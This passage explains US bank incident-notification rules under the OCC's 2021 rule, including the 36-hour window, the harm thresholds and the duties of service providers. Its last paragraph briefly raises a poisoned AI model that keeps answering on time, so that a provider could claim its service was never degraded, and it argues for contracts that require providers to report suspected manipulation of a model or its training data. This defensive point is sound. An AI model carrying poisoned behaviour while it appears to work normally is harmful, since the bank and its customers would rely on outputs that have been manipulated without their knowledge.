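Under a rule summarised in the OCC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2021), US banks have 36 hours to report an incident after determining that it is serious enough to require notification. The incident must have caused actual harm to an information system or its data, and must also threaten the viability of the bank's operations, prevent customers from reaching their accounts, or affect financial stability. The summary gives no monetary threshold, so a $280,000 fraud would rarely require notification at a large bank, though a similar loss could be a major incident in the EU.

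The rule was still in force in July 2026. That month, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) contrasted it with the regulators' own promise to banks, which banks can't enforce, to tell them within 72 hours about breaches at the regulators' agencies.

A bank's service providers must also notify it as soon as possible about incidents that materially disrupt or degrade their services for at least four hours. A provider could argue that a poisoned model has not degraded the service if it still answers every request on time. The bank's contract should therefore require the provider to report any suspected manipulation of the model or its training data, even if the service never stopped.
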